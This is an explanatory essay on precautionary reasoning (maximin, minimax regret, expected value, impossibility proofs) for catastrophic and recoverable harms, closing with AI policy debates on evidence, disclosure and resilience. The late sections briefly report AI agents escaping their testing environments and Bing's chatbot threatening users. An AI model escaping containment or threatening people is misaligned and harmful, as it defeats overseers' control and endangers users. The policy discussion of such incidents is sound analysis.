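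Suppose a $1 trillion loss has a 1% chance of occurring, and the only measure that would prevent it costs $50 billion. The expected saving is $10 billion, so someone who follows expected value would not buy the measure. Steel's rule could still recommend it, unless spending $50 billion would itself be the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. That seems a bad bargain if the 1% is well established and society could recover from the loss, but the measure may be well worth buying if the 1% is a guess and the true figure could easily be 10%.

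### Lowering the standard of evidence

Some writers think precaution should only lower the amount of evidence we need before we take a threat seriously. On this *epistemic* version, other considerations determine how we respond.

The main argument for this version depends on the difference between two kinds of error. Researchers testing for a danger usually start from the assumption that there isn't one, called the null hypothesis. They can then find a danger that does not exist (a *type I error*, or false positive) or miss one that does (a *type II error*, or false negative). With a fixed amount of data, reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. Scientists mostly guard against false positives, because other researchers will build on a false finding. A regulator may have more reason to guard against false negatives, since people could die if a dangerous product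 stays on sale.

Imagine 1,000 new chemicals, of which 100 are dangerous, and two standards of evidence:

| Standard | Dangerous chemicals flagged | Dangerous chemicals missed | Safe chemicals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 9 |
| Relaxed | 90 | 10 | 180 |

The relaxed standard catches 40 more dangerous chemicals but wrongly flags 171 more safe ones, so it is better if missing a dangerous chemical does more than about 4.3 times as much damage as wrongly flagging a safe one. That is almost certainly true if flagging a chemical means labeling the bottle or paying for another study, but it may not be true if flagging means a ban.

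John Harris and Søren Holm object that this kind of precaution distorts people's picture of the world, because it gives extra weight to evidence of danger but not to evidence of safety. That could hold back science and eventually do more harm than good. In the example, two thirds of the chemicals flagged under the relaxed standard are safe, so a scientist who concluded that every flagged chemical was dangerous would be wrong about most of them.

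In a reply described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen John distinguishes ordinary science, which aims at truth, from the science that regulators use to prevent harm. Toxicologists already work this way. To set an acceptable dose for humans, they divide a dose that seems acceptable in animals by a safety factor, usually 100. The factor is a cautious default that they can replace when they have better data, so they can use it without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats.

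This reply seems right to me, at least where the regulator has some idea of the probability. A regulator who thinks a chemical has a 5% chance of causing cancer can restrict it for that reason, without pretending the chance is 50%. But this reasoning is much the same as in the break-even test. The epistemic version adds more when there is no good estimate of the probability, because someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

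Steel connects that decision with an older argument in the philosophy of science, the argument from *inductive risk*. According to this argument, how much evidence we should demand before accepting a hypothesis depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, so scientists cannot keep value judgements out of their work entirely. Critics answer that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting as if it were true, so a scientist could report the evidence and leave the regulator to decide how to act.

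Lowering the standard of evidence can also lead to requiring no evidence at all. *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology* argues that people now often invoke precaution when nobody has demonstrated a risk, and warns that regulating without thorough assessment would be unscientific and arbitrary. Resnik's plausibility test offers some protection because it still requires a scientific argument for the threat.

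Who has to produce the evidence also matters. A company has a reason not to look for harm if it may sell a product until somebody else shows that the product is harmful. Requiring the company to show, to some reasonable standard, that the product is safe gives it a reason to do the research. For a poorly understood technology, that research may be worth more than any initial restriction.

### Hansson's dying lake

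People who agree on the evidence, and on how bad each outcome would be, can still disagree about which choice is the cautious one. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, imagines a lake that seems to be dying, for reasons that nobody fully understands. People can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. There are three scientific opinions:

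1. The iron will save the lake, which will otherwise die.
2. The lake will recover with or without the iron.
3. The lake will die with or without the iron.

Everyone agrees that the iron would harm land animals that drink from the lake, though this would be less bad than losing the lake. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. If the third opinion is right, adding iron brings both harms, for a total of −17.

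| | Opinion 1 | Opinion 2 | Opinion 3 | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Someone who follows maximin compares the worst outcomes and does nothing, because −12 is better than −17.

Someone who follows minimax regret asks how far each choice could fall short of the best one available. If the first opinion is right, doing nothing gives −12 when −5 was possible, a regret of 7. If either of the other opinions is right, adding iron harms the animals for no benefit, a regret of 5. Adding iron has the smaller maximum regret, so this person adds it.

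To calculate expected value, let *p* be the probability that the first opinion is right. Adding iron gains 7 with probability *p* and loses 5 with probability 1 − *p*, so it is better than leaving the lake alone when 7*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 5/12, or about 42%. If we have no idea which opinion is right and give each a one in three chance, we should leave the lake alone.

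Hansson equates precaution with avoiding the worst case, so he considers doing nothing the precautionary choice. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer to define precaution as minimax regret, because that rule gives some weight to forgone benefits. Steel notes that precaution can't be identical to two contradictory rules. An official who knows only that they should be cautious still doesn't know whether to add the iron.

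Steel's consistency test helps only after we have decided which harm matters. The iron passes if the aim is to keep lakes from dying, because it does not kill the lake, but it fails if the aim is to prevent any harm to wildlife.

The choice of rule matters a great deal for preparation, because maximin rejects any measure that costs money and might fail. Even if the iron's side effect shrank from 5 to 0.1, maximin would still favour doing nothing, because a dead lake with a slight side effect is worse than a dead lake without one. The same reasoning applies to the earlier $2 billion programme, which would avoid $100 billion of a $1 trillion loss. If the programme might not work at all, the worst outcome with it is a loss of $1.002 trillion, compared with $1 trillion without it, so a government that followed maximin would not fund it.

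Under minimax regret, the same government would prepare. If it paid for the programme and got nothing, its regret would be $2 billion. If it did not pay and the programme would have worked, its regret would be $98 billion. More generally, Chisholm and Clarke point out that minimax regret still favours a precaution of uncertain effectiveness if the damage without it could be large enough.

Each rule has a serious weakness. Maximin ignores how good the better outcomes are, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts it to cases that meet several conditions, including that people care little about the gains they give up. An option that nobody takes can change which option minimax regret favours. Suppose someone proposes adding lime to the lake instead, which would do harm of 3 and save the lake only if the third opinion is right. The largest regrets are now 14 for iron, 9 for doing nothing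 and 10 for lime. Minimax regret now favours doing nothing instead of iron, even though the values for both are unchanged.

### Rubin's beneficial precaution

Policymakers can avoid having to settle these disputes by looking for measures that would be useful whichever expert turns out to be right. The legal scholar Rubin (2020), in *Beneficial Precaution*, recommends this approach for the Singularity, which Rubin defines as the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. Some experts thought it was imminent and others thought it was science fiction, and policymakers outside the field could not easily tell who was right. If it came and nobody had prepared, Rubin expected extreme inequality and mass unemployment, and believed the resulting disruption would destroy democracy. A serious harm could therefore grow into something much closer to a catastrophe.

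Rubin advises choosing measures that would soften the crisis if it came, and that would bring immediate benefits or, at worst, do minor harm. The model is climate change. During the roughly three decades when specialists disagreed about it, governments could have invested in renewable energy, mass transit and intelligent buildings. These would have brought cleaner air, easier journeys and lower heating bills even if the planet had not warmed. For the Singularity, the proposals include job retraining and more money for the arts. Chisholm and Clarke had earlier recommended "dual purpose" policies on similar grounds.

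Subtracting the immediate benefit, *B*, from the cost gives a break-even probability of (*C* − *B*) / (*r* × *L*). If the $2 billion programme also brings $1.5 billion of benefits that do not depend on the harm, its break-even probability falls from 2% to 0.5%. If those benefits come to $2 billion or more, the programme is worth taking up whichever experts are right about the harm, even if the harm is impossible.

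But a measure whose immediate benefits cover its cost is worth taking whether or not anyone is worried about the technology. The threat changes the decision only when those benefits fall short of the cost. Even then, someone has to judge whether protection that society may not need is worth the remaining cost, a question the experts' disagreement left open.

A measure may also have large side benefits but do little to reduce the harm. Suppose one programme costs $2 billion, brings $2.5 billion in immediate side benefits and would prevent only $1 billion of the $1 trillion loss. Another also costs $2 billion but has no side benefits and would prevent $100 billion of the loss. At a 10% chance of harm, the expected value after costs is $0.6 billion for the first programme and $8 billion for the second. The first is the better choice only if the chance of harm is below about 2.5%.

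The climate analogy has the same difficulty. Renewable energy could replace the fuels that cause most of the warming, whereas better buildings and more trains would reduce only part of the emissions. But renewable energy was expensive for much of the period. Sunstein noted in 2003 that solar power and similar alternatives to coal and nuclear power still had problems of feasibility and expense. A government that insisted on immediate benefits or minor costs might therefore have delayed renewable energy even if it built more trains.

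Governments can partly avoid this by judging the two kinds of benefit separately. They can adopt any measure that pays for itself, then ask how much of the harm would remain if it occurred, and whether a more expensive measure to reduce that remaining harm would break even on its own. In the example, the first programme would still leave $999 billion of the loss, so the case for the second would be almost as strong as before.

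## The case for reserving precaution for catastrophe

Some writers think only catastrophe justifies departing from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would use that analysis for recoverable harms such as mass job loss, but take strong precautions against a catastrophe even if it is unlikely.

### Ruin and recoverable harm

Taleb and colleagues base this division on the mathematics of ruin, in which small risks, taken repeatedly, make destruction nearly certain. They measure a harm by adding up the destruction over its whole duration. A recession that costs $1 trillion a year for three years does $3 trillion of harm. If the destruction lasts forever, the total is infinite, and multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity. Benefits are finite, so none can outweigh such a risk.

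"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" sorts risks by whether the harm stays local or can spread through a whole system, and by whether it comes from many small events or mostly from a few enormous ones (a "fat-tailed" distribution). The paper applies the precautionary principle only to harm that is both systemic and fat-tailed. It places a modest amount of nuclear power outside this category, because people have studied the dangers at length and an accident would do local damage. It places genetically modified crops inside the category, because they can cross with wild plants and nobody could then separate the two.

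Precaution is still a reason to act against lesser harms, but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive. On this view, a government could have warned smokers early if it judged that the warning would do more good than harm.

Uncertainty also matters more when ruin is possible. Suppose a technology will cause a loss of between 80 and 120, with every figure in that range equally likely, and society would collapse at 180. If we become less sure of the estimate and widen the range to 0–200, the average loss is still 100, but society now has a 10% chance of collapse. Doubts about a model of a catastrophic risk are therefore a reason for more caution. If society could recover from any loss in the range, the extra uncertainty would not change the expected loss.

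If ruin is infinitely bad, however, a one-in-a-billion chance of it has the same expected value as a 50% chance, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer option. Taleb and colleagues reply in part that we can treat some risks as practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But no new technology has a record like that, so the conclusion depends mostly on which technologies are classed as ruinous. In 2014, when almost 90% of American corn was already genetically modified, Taleb and colleagues called for severe limits on such crops. Sunstein has since described the crop example as badly out of date.

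### Gardiner's four conditions

Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, arrives at a similar division without infinite values. Gardiner defends maximin, but only under four conditions. The first three come from the philosopher John Rawls, and Gardiner adds the fourth. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they are:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
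2. The people choosing care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

In one of Gardiner's examples, you choose between two options. The first will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second, because another $50 isn't worth the danger of being shot. Gardiner thinks climate change meets the same conditions, because its costs could be catastrophic, nobody has reliable probabilities for them, and the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions.

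Suppose a government is considering banning a technology that might leave a tenth of the workforce unemployed. The fourth condition holds, since we understand how machines replace workers. The first may hold too, although a government can often make a rough estimate.

The second condition usually fails. The technology might make many goods cheaper or improve medical care, and people care a lot about such gains. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes this condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Job loss is rarely that bad. Workers often accept a less secure job for higher pay, and governments replace part of lost wages.

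The third condition usually fails as well, because a country can recover from high unemployment. But whether an outcome is unacceptable depends on who suffers it. Gardiner's example of justified precaution is buying insurance. A house fire barely affects a country but can ruin a family, and the family only has to pay a premium to insure against it. Similarly, a worker who loses a job at 55 may never recover. Gardiner's conditions could therefore support guaranteeing each worker a minimum income, even if they don't support banning the technology.

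Preparation meets the second condition more easily than a ban does, since it costs money but leaves people free to use the technology. But Gardiner's argument gives little support to a retraining scheme that might fail, because such a scheme doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum.

The encyclopedia also describes a moral reason for treating catastrophe differently, given by the political theorist Catriona McKinnon. She compares two ways that climate policy could go wrong. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", we pay for precautions that turn out not to be needed. In "Methane Nightmare", we take no precautions, and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. McKinnon argues that we could accept the first outcome if we had to live with it ourselves, but not the second, so we should not risk imposing the second on future generations. The contrast is much weaker for a recoverable harm. People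 could live with either a wasted $2 billion programme or a $1 trillion recession, so we have to compare the size and likelihood of each loss.

Gardiner's conditions may also leave out some of what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the conditions don't match our intuitions about the standard cases. It claims that a handful of different practices, taken from navigation, together match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank the practices from weak to strong.

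### Sunstein on catastrophe and maximin

Although he rejects strong precaution as a general rule, Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends it for catastrophes. When a catastrophe is possible, he thinks it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case, for three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
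- Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits come much later.
- We sometimes have no probabilities, so we can't calculate an expected value.

The first two reasons are about mistakes people make when they should be following expected value, and only the third supports a different decision rule. The second also applies to many recoverable harms, since a retraining system costs money today and may not help anyone until after the next election.

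Sunstein has since looked more closely at whether maximin is a good rule when there are no probabilities. One objection is that Gardiner's version is trivial, because we obviously should remove a possible catastrophe if we can do so at almost no cost, and we don't need a principle to know that. But people usually disagree about a policy because the precaution is expensive or has risks of its own. The second condition then fails, so Gardiner's version doesn't apply.

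Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein rejects this because it assumes that people have probabilities and are ignoring them. He gives more weight to the objection that regulators rarely lack probabilities altogether. They can often say, for example, that a risk is between 1% and 5%, which may be enough for break-even reasoning.

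Following maximin can also use up money needed for other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing some hazards with an unknown chance of catastrophe and an equal number that would be very bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin, it will spend a great deal on each possible catastrophe and may have nothing left for harms that are very likely to happen.

Sunstein would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we would lose by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology could bring a country up to $2 billion a year or lose it up to $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a country that can easily afford the loss should probably allow the technology. Sunstein still considers strong measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.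 Both of his questions are matters of degree, so they are also useful for recoverable harms, where the answers would often justify a cheap preparation but only rarely a ban.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, argues that the best basis for precaution is risk-avoidance. A risk-avoidant decision-maker gives extra weight to worse scenarios, even when their probabilities are known, but doesn't consider only the worst one. For example, a cautious government might count a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as if it were 2%. It would then pay up to $20 billion to remove the risk, instead of $10 billion. Risk-avoidance therefore gives some support to precaution against recoverable harms, but only in proportion to their size and probability.

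### Proofs that precautionary rules are inconsistent

Several philosophers have tried to prove that a precautionary rule for catastrophes conflicts with other principles of rational choice. Martin Peterson published the first proofs in 2006. One concerns a simple rule that we should prefer whichever option is less likely to cause a catastrophe and be indifferent if the chances are equal.

Suppose option A has a 2% chance of killing 100 million people and a 1% chance of killing a billion. Option B has a 1% chance of killing 100 million and a 2% chance of killing a billion. Both have a 3% chance of catastrophe, so the rule ranks them equally. But A is clearly better, because it is less likely to kill a billion people. A defender can drop the part of the rule about equal chances, but the example shows the problem with treating all outcomes past a threshold as equally bad.

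Peterson's other proof uses a more careful rule, which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains in detail. It prefers the option less likely to cause a catastrophe only if the possible catastrophes are equally bad, their chances are not negligible, and the difference between those chances is large enough. Peterson shows that this rule contradicts three other assumptions taken together:

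- *Dominance*: we should not prefer an option whose outcome is never better, whatever the state of the world.
- *Ordering*: we can rank all the options consistently.
- *Trade-offs*: a change in the chance of catastrophe can exactly balance some change in the chances of ordinary outcomes.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but objects to the premises. One objection is that Peterson assumes we can list all the possible outcomes. Nobody could do this for CFCs before scientists discovered their effect on the ozone layer, and some defenders of precaution consider such cases the most important ones. Another is that the trade-off assumption begs the question, because the reason for singling out catastrophes is that ordinary benefits can't make up for them.

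The third objection is that Peterson's rule does not express precaution properly, because it compares only the most likely catastrophe under each option. An option with a 3% chance of one catastrophe would rank below an option with a 2% chance of each of three different catastrophes, although the second option is more dangerous overall.

Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could deal with each objection. Boyer-Kassem disagreed in a rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Steel separately objects to the word "exactly" in the trade-off assumption. If we know only that one outcome is "good" and another "catastrophic", and that the evidence for each is "strong" or "minimal", we can't say what would balance exactly.

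Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, avoids Steel's objection by assuming only that better chances of ordinary goods can at least make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe. Most people seem to accept trades like this. For instance, they support AI research because it may prevent traffic deaths and improve medical diagnosis, even though some scholars warn that it also increases the risk of catastrophe.

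Anyone who accepts such trades needs a way to keep tiny risks from determining every choice. Stefánsson proves that two ways of doing this lead to problems: ignoring small differences in the chance of catastrophe, and ignoring any chance below some threshold.

To see the trouble with ignoring small differences, suppose a government can develop a technology at three speeds, and its rule ignores differences of less than 0.8 percentage points:

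| Speed | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | $1 trillion |
| Medium | 1.5% | $2 trillion |
| Fast | 2% | $3 trillion |

Medium is only 0.5 points riskier than slow, so the government ignores the difference and prefers medium to slow for its larger benefit. It prefers fast to medium for the same reason, since fast is only 0.5 points riskier than medium. But it prefers slow to fast, because fast is a full point riskier than slow, which is too much to ignore. Whichever speed it picks, it prefers another one. This violates *transitivity*, the principle that if we prefer X to Y and Y to Z, we should prefer X to Z.

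The government's choice depends on how it divides up the decision. It ends up at fast if it speeds up in two steps, but stays at slow if it compares slow and fast directly. Comparing expected values avoids this cycle because it counts every difference. Each step adds $1 trillion of benefit and half a percentage point of risk, so fast is best if the catastrophe would cost less than $200 trillion, and slow is best if it would cost more.

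A threshold avoids the cycle but makes it hard to judge technologies one at a time. Suppose a regulator accepts any chance of catastrophe below 2%, and two unrelated chemicals that don't interact each have a 1.5% chance of causing one. The regulator should approve either chemical on its own, but not both, because together they have a chance of about 3%. Stefánsson concludes that the regulator would have to consider every chemical that anyone will ever apply to use at once, which is impossible. It could keep a running total and stop at 2%, but then it would approve whichever chemicals came first, even if later ones were more useful.

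Both of Stefánsson's results require that we can compare at least some likelihoods, so they don't apply under complete ignorance. Someone can also avoid their conclusions by rejecting all trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. Stefánsson considers this position too implausible to take seriously, but Boyer-Kassem thinks it may be what precaution requires.

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) drops the assumptions that we can compare all likelihoods and rank all options, and does not need dominance either. The second of his two theorems is that Peterson's more careful rule is inconsistent with the existence of even one pair of options where it is acceptable to choose the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. The proof is very short, because the rule never allows such a choice. A defender therefore can't keep the rule and allow a few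 exceptions, although the theorem doesn't show that the rule contradicts itself.

Stewart suggests using both kinds of reasoning in turn. A decision-maker would first keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. From those, they would choose the option whose lowest expected value across all the reasonable estimates is highest.

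Suppose reasonable estimates put the chance of a catastrophe at anywhere from 1% to 10%. Unrestricted use of a technology would bring $5 trillion, but the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Safeguards would cut the benefit to $3 trillion and the cost of the catastrophe to $30 trillion. A ban would prevent the catastrophe but cost $2 trillion. In trillions of dollars:

| Option | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% | Worst outcome |
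|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | 4 | −5 | −95 |
| Safeguards | 2.7 | 0 | −27 |
| Ban | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Maximin selects the ban. Stewart's procedure eliminates the ban in the first step, because it is not the best option at any probability between 1% and 10%. Unrestricted use is best at the low end of that range and safeguards are best at the high end, so both remain. The second step selects safeguards, because their lowest expected value is 0 rather than −5. The philosopher Paul Bartha and several co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value, which would select the ban.

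### What follows for lesser harms

None of these proofs is directly about recoverable harms, but a precautionary rule for such harms would face the same problems if it used sharp lines. Replacing "catastrophe" with "recession" in the example of the three speeds gives the same cycle. This cycle would be much harder to escape by refusing all trades, because hardly anyone believes that no benefit justifies a higher risk of recession, though someone might believe that about extinction.

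A threshold can also leave a government unprepared for harms it should expect. If it ignores every recoverable harm with less than a 2% chance of happening, and there are 50 independent ones with a 1.5% chance each, it will prepare for none of them. Yet there is about a 53% chance that at least one will happen.

A sharp line between recoverable harms and catastrophes causes a further problem. A government would weigh costs and benefits for a harm just short of the line, but might spend almost any amount to prevent a slightly worse one that crosses it. Taleb and colleagues can defend a line at extinction, because no recovery is possible beyond it, but a line at some number of deaths is harder to defend.

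A proportional rule avoids these jumps by giving each risk more weight as it becomes worse or more likely, but expected value already does nearly the same thing. A proportional rule can still be more cautious than expected value, for example by giving extra weight to bad outcomes or by using Stewart's second step when the probabilities are imprecise. Stewart's procedure does not require the harm to be a catastrophe, and it gives the same answer as expected value when there is only one reasonable estimate of the probabilities.

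### Cost-benefit analysis even for catastrophe

If a proportional rule is best for recoverable harms, it may be best for catastrophes too. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) rejects the precautionary principle even for threats that could kill tens of millions of people or cause human extinction. Phillips-Robins thinks American government agencies neglect such threats, but wants them to correct this with cost-benefit analysis.

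One argument is that officials can't avoid using probabilities. Someone at a crosswalk may say that the chance of an accident is unknowable, but by crossing or waiting they still treat it as low or high. Similarly, an official who does nothing about a danger is betting that acting isn't worth it. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should state their estimates and try to improve them.

Another argument is that maximin is far too cautious. Suppose a drug would save thousands of lives over ten years, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem. Maximin would reject the drug. But even if the problem would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is only 10. This counts against maximin as a general rule but not against Gardiner's version, since we have a probability for the danger and care a great deal about the lives the drug would save.

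Phillips-Robins has a better argument against versions of the precautionary principle that apply only above some level of plausibility. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory is not, so the threshold has to vary with the danger. Officials need numbers to set it correctly, and they can use those same numbers for cost-benefit analysis.

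The precautionary principle also gives officials little help in choosing between precautions. No policy can completely rule out a pandemic, so the worst case is much the same under all of them. Officials still have to decide how much to spend on vaccines, hospitals or disease surveillance, and being told to do something doesn't help them decide. This limitation matters especially for preparation, which usually reduces a harm without removing it.

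Cost-benefit analysis has problems of its own with extreme risks. Phillips-Robins considers an estimate that doubling carbon dioxide has a 5% chance of warming the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities follow a normal distribution, warming of more than about six degrees is unlikely. If the distribution has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly all its income on prevention. We can avoid this by capping how bad the outcome can be, but the result then depends heavily on the cap.

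Tiny probabilities of enormous losses can also dominate expected value calculations. A programme with a minute chance of preventing extinction could have a higher expected value than an air pollution programme that would almost certainly save thousands of lives. Phillips-Robins replies that a claim to save billions of lives is more likely to be wrong than a claim to save ten, so we should give it less credence. On some models, a programme's expected value falls as the claimed benefit rises.

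Because of these problems, Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies start with a cost-benefit analysis and then add a qualitative case, explaining in words why the policy makes sense. The proposal would add this advice to Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on how agencies assess new rules, and tell agencies not to ignore a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary level. A proposed executive order would require agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their area, with expert estimates of how likely and how large they are, and to propose ways of reducing them.

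The qualitative case could bring back some of the inconsistency that Stefánsson found. Phillips-Robins describes a series of policies, each slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but able to save many more lives. Each looks better than the last, until the chance of success is almost zero. If officials follow the calculation at every step but then reject the final policy as implausible and return to the first, their preferences form a cycle. The cycle may be worth accepting to avoid absurd results, but it means that cost-benefit analysis with a qualitative check is not fully consistent either.

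Recoverable harms mostly avoid these difficulties because the losses have a limit. A 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion justifies spending at most $1 billion, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, and a one-in-a-billion chance justifies only $1,000. A government that uses cost-benefit analysis for such harms therefore doesn't need a special rule to avoid spending too much on remote possibilities, though it still needs a rough idea of the probabilities.

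## Waiting for evidence, building resilience and building the capacity to regulate

Many people who oppose restricting a technology over an uncertain harm would still prepare for that harm. Some would watch for it and act once there is evidence. Others would strengthen the hospitals, power grids and other systems that the harm might affect. Still others would leave the technology mostly alone for now but prepare governments to regulate it well later. Their arguments concern both recoverable harms, such as waves of cyberattacks, and catastrophes that are possible but not expected. Nearly all of their recent writing is about AI.

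### Watching closely and acting quickly

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious, argues that governments should prepare to react quickly to evidence of harm rather than regulate for speculative harms. A rule made too early may stop the experiments that would show whether the danger is real, so the uncertainty used to justify the rule persists. Engineers may also design their systems around the rule, and changing those designs later can be harder than repealing the rule.

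The engineer proposes an "observatory" with the technical staff to study how people use a technology. It would have access to relevant data, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and pass its findings to bodies with the power to change a system or restrict a particular use. This work has to start before the evidence arrives. So prof serious wants governments to start preparing for a technology's effects while they wait to restrict it.

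How well this works depends on how fast a government reacts. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of doing $100 billion of damage a year until the government restricts it. The restriction ends the damage but costs $20 billion a year in lost benefits. Restricting the technology from the start costs $200 billion over ten years. A government that waits, and needs one year to notice the harm and act, has an expected cost of $84 billion. If it needs six years, the expected cost is $204 billion, and it would have done slightly better to restrict the technology from the start. (The comparison also assumes that society can recover from the damage done in the meantime.)

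The engineer makes an exception for failures with "a credible technical basis", which good engineering should prevent. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, because many credible risks would probably qualify. Near misses also count as evidence, and AI has had several. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments.

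The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank, made an older argument for waiting in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It favours an "innovation principle", under which governments should encourage new technologies and fix specific problems if they occur, because most do more good than harm and pose modest, reversible risks. ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

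One of ITIF's examples is the radio chip in American passports. Campaigners warned in 2005 that the chips would turn passports into "terrorist beacons", but the feared tracking never happened and the chips now speed up passport checks. Another example is a taxi trade group that wanted New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years, partly to protect jobs. ITIF thinks governments may regulate such cars for safety but should not hold them back because of possible job losses. Yet the recommendations listed in its press release include helping workers who have to change jobs, which is a way to prepare for the same harm.

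The record of most technologies is a reasonable starting point for judging a new one, though less so for a transformative one.

### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent the evidence from appearing. They also point out that industries have used this demand to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

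Tobacco companies already had much of the evidence they were asking for. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. In 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty, while privately funding research that reinforced the link between smoking and harm. The first American regulation came 12 years later and only required a warning on the packet. Waiting for evidence and then reacting fast would have failed in this case, because the companies had the best evidence and a reason to hide it.

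*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reviews work by other researchers who think AI companies use similar methods, such as funding academic research and controlling the data and computing power that researchers need. Casper and colleagues give a smaller example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

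These cases show that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it usually is one. The tobacco and fossil fuel cases are famous because the harm was real. A fair count would also include cases where companies asked for delay and the feared harm did not occur, as with the passport chips.

The cases do give a strong reason to make companies disclose what they know. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list nutritional content is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, since those rules produce the missing understanding.

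They list 15 such measures, including a government institute to study AI, a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, the institute.

Disclosure helps most when there is already something to disclose, but some failures give little warning. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. That record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. A government may have to estimate the damage from harms like this without a past case. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same done for the most severe AI risks.

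### Defences that work whatever the source

The case for building resilience depends less on this argument about evidence, because a well-defended hospital is better off whether or not the feared attack comes from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recommend resilience as the main policy for AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal but over decades. They think a catastrophe from AI acting against its users' intentions is speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero.

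They worry more about large harms short of catastrophe, such as job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, mass surveillance and a weaker free press. Society could recover from some of these, though an authoritarian government with good surveillance might be hard to remove.

Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords, is a form of misuse that can be defended against without restricting the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a thief, and one that refused all such requests would be useless to honest people. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training stop the attack at a later point, and they work just as well against emails that people write themselves.

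Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political reason for treating preparation and restriction differently. They think a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build an AI model limits freedom in this way, but paying for better defences does not. If they are right, restriction needs stronger evidence than preparation even when the two cost the same.

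They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- general protection for democracy, for example support for the free press and fair labour markets
- the means to make good decisions later, such as research on risks, technical experts in government and transparency rules for developers
- protections that help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers
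- measures that spread AI and its oversight more widely, such as releasing open models that anyone can download, and having several regulators instead of one

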